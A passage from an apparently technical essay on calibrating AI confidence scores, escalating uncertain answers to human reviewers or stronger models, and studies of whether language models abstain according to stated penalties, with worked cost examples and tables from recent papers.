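In the example, the first two corrections change the confidence to 0.64 for legal answers and 0.99 for routine ones. The owner then reviews the legal answers and uses the rest, for a loss of 280.

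Overlapping groups can require more rounds of correction. Suppose the collection also includes questions in foreign languages, and only 23 of the 50 legal answers in this group are right. A third correction lowers the confidence of these 50 to 0.46. The other 150 legal answers are still at 0.64, although 70% of them are right, so a fourth correction raises them to 0.70.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of cases it affects multiplied by the square of the gap. The first two together lower it by 0.0196, the whole grouping loss between routine and legal questions. As with the earlier recalibration algorithms, these reductions limit the number of rounds. If every corrected cell contains at least a share γ of the cases, there can be at most 1/(γκ²) corrections.

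Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a single-pass version that uses the decision tree's regions as groups and replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its bin and region. This adds almost no work once the developer has estimated the grouping loss, but in their tests it improved decisions less than retraining or adding a second model did. Smaller regions always lead to better decisions in theory, but very small regions contain too few labelled cases to give reliable frequencies.

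Labelled data is generally the main constraint on multicalibration. Ten groups and ten bins make 100 cells, and each needs its own labelled cases. Estimating the accuracy of the legal answers to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 350 labelled legal answers. A random sample of all the answers would need to be nearly 1,800 answers to contain that many legal ones.

A decision may need much less data than a precise estimate. In a sample of 30 legal answers, the owner would expect about 19 to be right. If legal answers were right 90% of the time, a sample would have 19 or fewer right answers less than once in 10,000 samples. Thirty labels would therefore usually be enough to justify reviewing the legal answers, but not to set their confidence accurately.

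### An audit of models that choose from a list

A recent audit of typed decision models shows how much an overall calibration score can hide in practice. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines these as models that receive a text and a question with a fixed list of options, and return only a probability for each option. The program that sends the request writes the list, so the options can change from one request to the next. The program can then apply a cutoff to the probabilities without interpreting any text.

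In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model of this kind and the one described earlier in the test on alignment failures. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release. They found clear gains in speed and cost, but no evidence that producing probabilities this way is more accurate than reading them from a comparable language model.

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) compared Jev with several versions of Laya, a similar model that anyone can download. For each of 2,000 requests to a voice assistant, in both Portuguese and English, the models had to pick what the user wanted from five options. Brom used half of the requests to fit the corrections and the other half to measure the results.

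The main correction was temperature scaling, the one-number adjustment mentioned earlier. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident and one below 1 makes it more confident. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and often returns exactly 1.00, which no temperature can change, so Brom left its output as it was. These are the results for Portuguese:

| Model | Accuracy | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Median ECE by topic | Worst ECE by topic |
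|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 94.7% | none | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.077 |
| Laya multilingual | 73.1% | 1.77 | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.312 |
| Laya typed-decisions | 73.9% | 0.55 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.115 | 0.226 |
| Laya multilingual, trained further on such requests | 97.3% | 1.28 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.083 |

Temperature scaling corrected the general overconfidence of Laya multilingual and the general underconfidence of Laya typed-decisions. But a single temperature can't correct errors that differ between topics. Laya multilingual had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 overall and 0.312 on requests about dates and times.

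Part of this contrast comes from small samples, as Brom acknowledges. Some topics had as few as 30 requests, spread over up to 15 bins. With five cases in each bin and frequencies around 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.13. The median of 0.142 could therefore be mostly noise, but 0.312 is probably too high to be noise alone.

Brom also calculated costs for the running example, where an error costs as much as ten reviews and the cutoff is 0.9. Laya multilingual cost 0.99 per request before temperature scaling and 0.79 after it, while reviewing everything would have cost 1. Jev cost about 0.25. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya multilingual cost 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so reviewing everything would have been better for its owner. Its overall ECE was low after scaling, but the answers above the new cutoff of 0.99 were still wrong more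 than 1% of the time.

Brom tried to set a separate cutoff for each category, but there was too little data for this to work. The 1,000 labelled requests fell into 59 predicted categories, an average of about 17 per category. Brom first chose cutoffs that made the accepted answers in each category 99% accurate on the labelled requests. On new requests, accuracy fell below 99% in 34% to 85% of the trials. A stricter rule, which required statistical evidence of 99% accuracy, accepted no answers because it needed at least 298 accepted cases per category, even if all of them were correct.

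Calibration within every group doesn't help all users equally. When Brom tested Jev on 52 language versions of the requests, Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in each. An owner with a cutoff based on costs could feel fairly safe using it in all of them. But a cutoff chosen on English requests to keep accepted answers 95% accurate met that target in only 8 of the other 51 versions. Jev was about 96% accurate in English, so the cutoff accepted almost every answer, and a drop in accuracy of more than about one percentage point was enough to miss the target.

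A model can be well calibrated for one task and badly calibrated for another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on social science labelling tasks and found a median ECE of 0.157. The ECE was 0.063 for recognising features of Indian English and 0.538 for judging empathy in peer-support conversations. On the empathy task, 38% of the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, about the same as the base rate of 37%. Ibrahim and Zaki counted a label as right if it matched a single reference label, so part of this error may reflect disagreement about what counts as empathy.

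### Who chooses the groups

Multicalibration protects only the groups in the collection, so someone has to choose them. The owner might list topics because mistakes about legal or medical questions would be harmful. Checking those topics wouldn't reveal a problem with foreign languages, or with one kind of legal question that is much harder than the rest.

The alternative is to let an algorithm search for groups, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues' decision tree does. This can find differences that nobody suspected. But the tree looks for regions in the model's representation of the text, so it can't separate cases that the model represents in the same way. The regions may also have no obvious meaning, which makes it harder to explain to a customer or reviewer why the system treats certain cases differently.

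A provider with many clients doesn't know which groups matter to each client, just as it doesn't know each client's loss function. A law firm may need separate groups for contracts and criminal cases, while a shop needs only one for all legal questions. The client could make its own corrections, but would need its own labelled cases.

The system must be able to tell which group a case belongs to before it acts, whoever chooses the groups. It can escalate legal answers only if something has already marked the questions as legal, and each marking mistake puts an answer in the wrong group. The condition that a cell must contain enough cases also matters, especially when the groups are groups of people, because it excludes the smallest groups. Errors in those groups affect the overall score least, so they are the easiest to miss.

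### Combining calibrated forecasters

A second forecaster's predictions can reveal differences in risk among cases with the same confidence, even when nobody has identified what distinguishes those cases. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated rain forecasters, shown here for 900 days.

| Days | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
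|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 301–600 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 601–900 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A user can work out the last column without any weather records. Forecaster 2 gives 2/3 only for the first 300 days, so it must rain on 200 of them. Forecaster 1 gives 1/3 for the first 600 days, which also means 200 rainy days. All 200 fall in the first 300 days, so the next 300 must be dry. Forecaster 1 gives 2/3 only for the last 300 days, so it must rain on 200 of those.

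Suppose a user loses 1 for each needless preparation and 1 for each rainy day without preparation. Following either forecaster alone leads to a loss of 300, while using both reduces it to 200. Averaging the two forecasts is worse than following either one, because the average never exceeds 1/2. A user who prepares only above that level therefore never prepares and loses 400. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averages of calibrated forecasts are generally not calibrated.

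Usually the forecasts only narrow down the possible frequencies. Guo and colleagues propose choosing the rule that does best in the worst case consistent with every forecaster's calibration. Kiyani and colleagues apply the same kind of caution to a single forecaster. Linear programming can find the rule. The rule's guaranteed result is at least as good as that of the best rule based on one forecaster, apart from a margin proportional to the forecasters' calibration error.

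This method would have helped the hospital in the earlier example of two calibrated illness models. Each model gave 50 patients a 0.90 chance of illness, so 45 of those 50 must be ill. Both models gave 0.90 to the same 40 patients, and each also gave it to ten patients whom the other did not. Even if all 40 are ill, at least five patients in each group of ten must be ill too, so treating these 20 patients is at least as good as not treating them. The hospital would lose between 8 and 18 by treating them, compared with 18 by following either model, and it could have known this without checking any past outcomes.

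The hospital needs to know how often each combination of forecasts occurs. Guo and colleagues show that a user can learn this over time from the forecasts alone if the combinations come from a fixed distribution, but not if the combinations can change arbitrarily. A user who also sees the outcomes can do better by learning the best action for each combination separately. Learning them separately becomes difficult with many forecasters, since five forecasters with ten possible values each can produce 100,000 combinations.

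## Sending uncertain cases to human review

So far, we have assumed that the person reviewing the 1,000 answers catches every error and has time for every answer. Real reviewers miss errors and run out of time. The decision to escalate a case therefore depends on whether the reviewer has time for it and is likely to catch an error, as well as on the model's confidence.

### Chow's rule

The cutoff of 0.9 is an instance of a rule that Chow derived in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. The rule suits the users described earlier who can say "I don't know" for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and c for declining, the classifier declines whenever the most likely label has a probability below 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) explains that this minimises the expected penalty.

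When c is 0.1, as in the running example, the rule has the model answer a yes/no question with "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.9 and "no" if it is below 0.1. Cases in between go to a reviewer. This middle band shrinks as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears when c reaches 0.5, because the more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule needs much less. If c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An owner with one fixed c only has to know whether each answer's probability is above or below the cutoff. The objection is stronger when c varies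 from case to case, because the probabilities then have to be right wherever a cutoff might fall.

### Reviewers who miss errors

Suppose reviewers catch only 60% of errors but never spoil a right answer. The expected loss from reviewing an answer is then 1 for the review plus 4(1 − p) for the errors that get through. The expected loss from using the answer is still 10(1 − p). Using it is at least as good when 6(1 − p) ≤ 1, so the cutoff falls from 0.9 to about 0.83. In general, the owner should use an answer when

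p ≥ 1 − r / (hL),

where r is the cost of a review, L is the loss from an undetected error and h is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Less reliable reviewers should therefore get fewer cases. If they caught only 10% of errors, reviewing even an answer that was certain to be wrong would save no more than it cost.

The three-value model from the first section has no answers between 0.83 and 0.9, so its owner still uses the 500 answers at 0.95 and reviews the rest. But the loss rises from 900 to 1,480 because reviewers miss 58 of the 145 errors in the reviewed group. The owner couldn't have foreseen this from better calibration, since the model's confidence reflects its own chance of error, not the reviewers'.

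Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones. If they did this to 5% of the right answers they saw, the cutoff would fall further, to about 0.77.

### Limited reviews and varying stakes

When reviewers can't check every answer below the cutoff, the owner has to decide which ones they check first. If all errors are equally harmful, reviewers should start with the least confident answers. If the stakes vary, the owner should rank answers by (1 − p) × stake, the expected loss from using each one. An answer at 0.95 can then go before one at 0.70, so the ranking needs calibrated probabilities, not just the correct order from least to most likely to be right, as the earlier example of a reviewer with time for one answer showed.

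The ranking also assumes that every review takes the same time. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes for these four answers:

| Answer | Confidence | Stake | Expected loss if used | Minutes to review | Expected loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |

Reviewing answer 1 uses all the available time and avoids an expected loss of 5. Reviewing the other three takes the same time and avoids an expected loss of 9, so the owner should rank answers by the expected loss avoided per minute of review.

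Researchers have built limits of this kind into escalation rules. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases on which the classifier abstains below a set level. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling e-commerce data that tunes its cutoff for human review under a review budget. A separate rule chooses between two models for the remaining cases, and the paper claims optimality only for that rule.

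Predicting how many tokens an extra model call will use can be much easier than predicting whether it will improve the answer. *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) allocates extra calls under a token limit. Its predictions explained 93% of the variation in the calls' token use, but its ranking of which calls would improve the answer had an AUROC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

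### Learning to defer

A low confidence shows that the model may be wrong, but not that the reviewer will do better. Methods for learning to defer take both into account. Let m be the model's answer, d the answer after review, and c the cost of a review. The aim is to choose which cases to keep and which to defer so as to minimise

E[ℓ(m, Y) × 1{keep} + (ℓ(d, Y) + c) × 1{defer}],

where ℓ is the loss from giving that answer when the truth is Y. If every error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the best rule defers a case when

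Pr[reviewer right | case] − Pr[model right | case] > 0.1.

The difference on the left is the chance that the reviewer fixes an error minus the chance that the reviewer introduces one. Cases that both the model and the reviewer would get wrong cancel out, so escalating them costs 1 without correcting any errors.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.70 to 200 answers, and 70% of them are right. Half of the questions are clear, and a reviewer would spot the model's errors on them. The other half depend on ambiguous records, which also mislead reviewers.

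| Questions | Answers | Model right | Reviewer right | Loss if used | Loss if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 70 | 95 | 300 | 150 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 70 | 72 | 300 | 380 |

Chow's rule, applied as if the reviewer were perfect, would send all 200 questions to review, for a loss of 530. Sending only the clear questions to review would reduce the loss to 450. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of question because they differ only in how well the reviewer does on them.

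To learn a rule for when to defer to a person, a developer needs past cases with the model's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases where people are least accurate.

Some of the cases that are difficult for models also seem to be difficult for people. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), language models judged which of two chatbot replies was better and abstained when they were unsure. Three to five people then judged each comparison. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority where the models gave a verdict, but only 82% where the models abstained. A single reviewer is therefore less reliable on the cases that a confidence cutoff sends to review.

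### When the second opinion comes from another model

Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, counted the errors that a second opinion fixed and those it introduced. The task was to decide whether a news article was negative, neutral or positive about a particular person or organisation. The main model was wrong on 20% of 2,155 Slovenian examples and on 42% of its 216 least confident predictions, so its confidence helped to find errors. The researchers then tried several second opinions on those 216 predictions.

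| Second opinion | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Errors among the 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Answer from a second classifier | 24 | 59 | 125 |
| Average of the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | 112 |
| Large language model, name hidden | 8 | 17 | 99 |
| Large language model, name shown | 11 | 9 | 88 |

The second classifier did the most harm, even though it fixed the most errors. It was much weaker than the main model across the whole dataset. Even the best option removed a net total of only two errors out of a possible 90. On English political news, by contrast, both averaging and the language model improved the results. Escalating 20% of cases instead of 10% improved the results in only seven of 18 comparisons.

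In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes difficult cases to a stronger one. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested this on 250 school mathematics problems with two versions of Gemma 3, the larger about 12 times the size of the smaller. Their accuracy figures imply this breakdown:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
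|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

Escalation could help with only 20% of the problems, although the small model was wrong on 63%. Pishehvar and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so some of the shared errors may be unfinished solutions.

The escalation signal was how much ten answers from the small model disagreed in meaning. It predicted the small model's errors well (AUROC 0.871) but was worse at predicting whether the large model would fix them (AUROC 0.734). On a further 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648. An evaluation that measures only how well a signal finds errors can therefore overstate the signal's value for escalation.

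The cascade was still more accurate than the large model alone, because it kept some right answers to problems the large model would have gotten wrong. With 56% of problems escalated, it got 52.8% right, compared with 48.4% for the large model. But taking ten samples for every problem meant the cascade used 39% more compute than the large model, if compute is proportional to model size. With five samples, some settings matched or exceeded the large model's accuracy with less compute.

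Pishehvar and colleagues also warn that a signal may reflect only how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement among samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.830. A simple rule based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.839 without calling a model.

### Escalation with a guaranteed agreement rate

Some owners set a target for the accuracy of the answers they use, instead of putting a price on errors. Jung and colleagues give a method that meets such a target with high probability. They measure accuracy as agreement with human preferences, and use 500 comparisons with human labels to choose the cutoff:

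1. Start with a very strict cutoff, such as 0.999, and measure how often the model disagrees with people above it.
2. Compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate that holds with 90% probability.
3. Lower the cutoff step by step for as long as the upper limit stays within the target, and keep the last cutoff that passes.

They apply this to a cascade of three models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model either gives a verdict or passes the comparison to the next, and the last one may abstain. They estimate a model's confidence by asking for its verdict several times, each time showing it different examples of human preferences. This reduced GPT-4's ECE on one benchmark from 0.217 to 0.095.

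The next table shows results for a target of 85% agreement on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Jung and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How the cutoff was chosen | Comparisons judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest cutoff that met the target on the labelled sample | 60.9% | 54.4% |
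| Cascade, upper limit within the target | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the cutoff by taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost always failed, because the model was overconfident. The lowest cutoff that worked on the labelled sample failed nearly half the time on new comparisons, because some cutoffs work on the sample only by luck. The upper limit allows for that luck.

The guarantee covers only the comparisons that the cascade judges. People would have to judge the other 37%. This version of the cascade asked each model for five verdicts and cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 for a single verdict on every comparison. A version with one verdict per model cost about a third less than GPT-4 alone and judged 61% of the comparisons.

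Meeting an accuracy target doesn't always minimise losses. In the three-value model, 86% of the 800 answers at 0.95 and 0.80 are right, so they would meet an 85% target. But using the 300 answers at 0.80 leads to a loss of 750, and having a perfect reviewer check them would reduce that loss to 300.

### A cost-aware policy for content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested an escalation policy for online content moderation that uses explicit costs. A language model decides whether an item breaks a rule, or flags the evidence or the rule itself as unclear. A second, much simpler model then uses the language model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and any such flag to estimate the probability that the decision is right. If the estimate is below a cutoff, the item goes to a human.

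The researchers tested the policy with up to nine language models on English texts and on short videos in 12 languages. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error and assumed that reviewers catch every error. With GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported cost was $38 under the policy, compared with $132 under the best rule based on token probabilities alone.

These dollar figures exaggerate the saving. The researchers' formula charges for every review and every missed error, but also subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch. A caught error already saves money because nobody pays for it as a missed one, so the formula counts the benefit twice. The published totals make it possible to estimate the costs without the extra credit:

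| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught, out of 150 | Reported cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best rule from token probabilities | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Second model | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

The second model caught about as many errors as the token-probability rule with fewer than half the reviews. But using it to choose which decisions to review still cost almost as much as having no reviews. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing a group of decisions reduces the total cost only if more than 64% of them are wrong. About 68% of the decisions that the second model escalated were wrong, compared with 31% for the token-probability rule.

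Double counting also distorts the choice of cutoff. Chow's rule would escalate a decision only if its probability of being right was below 0.36, but the formula raises that cutoff to 0.68. In the study, the best cutoff under the formula was usually close to 0.5.

On the videos, the second model reduced reviews for GPT-4o mini from 107 to 80 but did not reduce them for two of the open models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was worse than token probabilities at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

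Reports of what was unclear can also help direct the review. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with an unclear rule to improve the rule. Sending all unclear cases to people need not increase the workload. *READY or Not* (2026) compared doing so with escalation based on a confidence signal alone, in a task where a verdict could be yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". Over 496 policies, an average of 48.9% of cases went to people when every indeterminate verdict was reviewed, compared with 53.0% when the signal alone was used.

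### Cancer treatment histories

In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' past decisions to choose the next cases for review. Researchers who select cancer patients for a study often need to know each patient's line of therapy, the number of successive stages of treatment they have had. Whenever a patient's drugs change, someone has to decide whether a new line has begun. GPT-5 mini made this decision for 780 drug changes in the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and disagreed with clinicians on 56.

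The errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the changes but only 5% of the errors. Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of the changes but 34% of the errors, because the right decision in those cases often depended on a reason the record didn't state.

The researchers' method sorts the changes into patterns, such as adding or repeating a drug, and estimates the model's error rate for each pattern and type of decision. Suppose clinicians reviewed six repeated treatments and called two of them new lines. The method adds one imaginary decision of each kind, so the initial chance that a model's "no new line" label is wrong is (2 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 3/8. Suppose the model had labeled five of the six cases "no new line" and clinicians overturned one of those labels. The method gives the initial estimate the weight of four cases,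 so the updated chance of error is (1 + 4 × 3/8) / (5 + 4), or about 28%.

The method multiplies the confidences for all of a patient's changes to get the chance that the whole history is right. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest values, and the method updates its estimates after each round. The language model also receives the clinicians' decisions as guidance for later cases.

Oni and colleagues simulated this process on 100 random groups of 100 patients, with seven reviews per round. They measured how many patients clinicians had to review before unreviewed errors remained in at most 5% of the group.

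| How patients were chosen | Share reviewed to reach 5% error | Unreviewed patients fully right after 28% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% | 70.1% |
| By the model's stated confidence | 62.2% | 77.7% |
| By evidence from past reviews | 44.6% | 85.4% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% | 93.6% |

The new method needed 28% less review than using the model's stated confidence and 46% less than random selection. The stated confidence was of little use because the model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions. With scores this similar, multiplying them together mostly measured the length of a patient's history.

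The new confidence was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.058 compared with 0.278. Calibration affects when a team stops reviewing. The figures in the table assume that the team can see when the error reaches 5%, but in practice it has to estimate the error from the confidences of the unreviewed patients. By that estimate, the error reached 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients with the new method and 84% with the model's stated confidence. Both percentages are higher than those in the table, but the new method would still save a third of the reviews.

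The simulation treats the clinicians' decisions as correct. It also uses only 136 patients, so the 100 groups overlap heavily and the results may be specific to this sample. Less consistent reviewers would give the method weaker evidence, and their mistakes would enter the guidance for later cases. Reviews of the least certain cases also may not represent the other cases well.

### Overloaded reviewers and automatic approval

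When reviewers approve most of a model's answers, the model may be accurate or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tested a system that extracts information from clinical-trial plans. To build the answer key, they had GPT-5 compare three candidate answers for each item, choose a final answer and state its confidence. Human experts upheld 35 of GPT-5's 40 least confident decisions and all 24 decisions randomly sampled from the rest.

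With the running example's costs, the 40 reviews would have cost 40 and avoided a loss of 50, so they would have been barely worthwhile. The comparison is also too small to show that errors were concentrated among the low-confidence decisions. Even if 10% of the other decisions had been wrong, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors about 8% of the time. Only one expert checked each low-confidence decision, so the results don't show whether a second expert would have overturned more of them.

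Reviewers may check less carefully when they have too many cases. Suppose they catch 90% of errors when they get 200 answers, but only 60% when they get 500 in the same time. With the three-value model, sending them only the 200 answers at 0.60 leads to a total loss of 1,420. Also sending the 300 answers at 0.80 raises the loss to 1,480. Under the cutoff formula, the answers at 0.80 should still be reviewed, because the cutoff is 0.89 with a 90% catch rate and 0.83 with a 60% catch rate. The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, so it leaves out the additional errors that reviewers miss among the answers at 0.60 when they also have to check those at 0.80.

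In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) argue that false alarms can quickly overload reviewers in medicine. They propose, but don't test, having a stronger model check the cases flagged by a cheaper one, so that people see only those that are still unresolved or carry high risks.

Whether such a filter saves money depends on the errors it lets through. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which Jev, the decision model described earlier, screens the work of other AI systems before a more expensive language model reviews it. The screen lowers the cost of checking if it costs less to run than the reviews it avoids. Suppose each review costs 1 unit and each missed error costs 10. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a screen flags 80 of them along with 45 right ones, it avoids 875 reviews and saves 875 units,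 but the 20 errors it misses cost 200. Compared with having a perfect reviewer check every answer, the screen saves at most 675 units.

Reviewers also need the means to find and correct errors. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. A reviewer who can't see the source documents or can't change the result may catch hardly any errors, however much time they have. In the running example, review isn't worth its cost if reviewers catch 10% of errors or fewer.

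Both Bachar et al. and Oni et al. assume perfect reviewers, so their results don't show how catch rates change with workload. An owner can measure the catch rate by adding known wrong answers to the normal queue. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 such answers, the true rate would probably be between 46% and 74%, which corresponds to a cutoff between 0.78 and 0.86. Repeating the test in quiet and busy weeks would show how much the catch rate depends on the number of reviews.

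## Whether language models act on their own confidence

In the previous section, a rule outside the model compared the model's confidence with a cutoff. A language model can also decide itself whether to answer a question. That works only if its confidence is good enough and it acts on that confidence.

### The rule for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score for giving it is

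c − λ(1 − c).

This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

Setting A = λ and B = 1 in the earlier formula A/(A + B) gives a cutoff of 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.91 when λ is 10 and 0.99 when λ is 100. The decision depends only on the chance that the chosen answer is right, so top-answer calibration is the relevant kind.

The costs in the running example correspond to λ = 9. If the three-value model from the first section answered all 1,000 questions, it would score 815 − 9 × 185 = −850. If it answered only the 500 questions where its confidence was 0.95, it would score 460 − 9 × 40 = 100. A model that always abstains scores zero, so any model with a negative score would do better by never answering.

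### Stating the penalty in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes writing such penalties into the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. The evaluator picks a target t, tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each error, which makes t the cutoff for answering. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for a target of 0.9. (The paper lists 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams have worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. Nine of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

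Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the penalty for wrong answers. Otherwise, a cautious model will score best under a large penalty and a model that guesses will score best under a small one. When the penalty is stated, a single model can score best under every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at every confidence target, it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target and abstains otherwise. An evaluator can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model for a number. They leave open whether existing models behave this way.

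### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, using a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models from 2025 the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and asked for an answer and a confidence level, but let the models reply "ABSTAIN" instead. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

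The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. The prompt asked for "your best answer", which may have encouraged guessing, but a second prompt that told the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low made almost no difference.

To measure the loss, Wang and colleagues compared the score from each model's own choices with the score it would have had if a program had applied the cutoff to its stated confidence. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the cutoff. The table shows averages over penalties of 10 or more.

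| Benchmark and model | ECE | Average confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score, own choices | Score, cutoff imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: GPT-5-mini | 0.580 | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPQA Diamond: Gemini 3 Flash | 0.066 | 0.95 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
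| GPQA Diamond: GPT-5-mini | 0.089 | 0.86 | 16% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPQA Diamond: GPT-5-nano | 0.089 | 0.68 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |

### Poor confidence and unused confidence

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence that the information was useful. The ten models had ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85 on it, and at these penalties all ten scored below zero even with the cutoff imposed, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

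Imposing the cutoff makes it possible to separate losses due to poor confidence from losses due to unused confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash scored −0.517. Applying the cutoff to its stated confidence would have avoided about two-thirds of this loss, which is the part due to unused confidence. The remaining 0.169 came from wrong answers for which the model's stated confidence was above the cutoff.

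A large improvement under the imposed cutoff doesn't prove that the confidence was informative. GPT-5-nano improved the most, but its average confidence was 0.51 and the cutoff was never below 0.91, so the program made it abstain on almost every question. It would have done slightly better by stating 50% every time and so always abstaining. Only a score above zero shows that the confidence could be used to pick out answers worth giving.

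GPQA Diamond is a cleaner test because the three models in the table were fairly well calibrated on it. All three still scored below zero when they made their own choices, and imposing the cutoff removed the whole loss, so their problem on this benchmark was that they didn't act on their confidence. A model that was always right would score only 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100, so the scores of 0.007 are less small than they look.

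A model can also do better by ignoring its own confidence when that confidence is inaccurate. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was right much more often than its stated confidence implied. At high penalties, the imposed cutoff withheld right answers, which lowered the model's score from 0.005 to 0.002.

### Judging an answer and deciding whether to give it

Models may fail to use their confidence because they have to do several things at once. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models should always have refused. On GPQA questions, they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a simple gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

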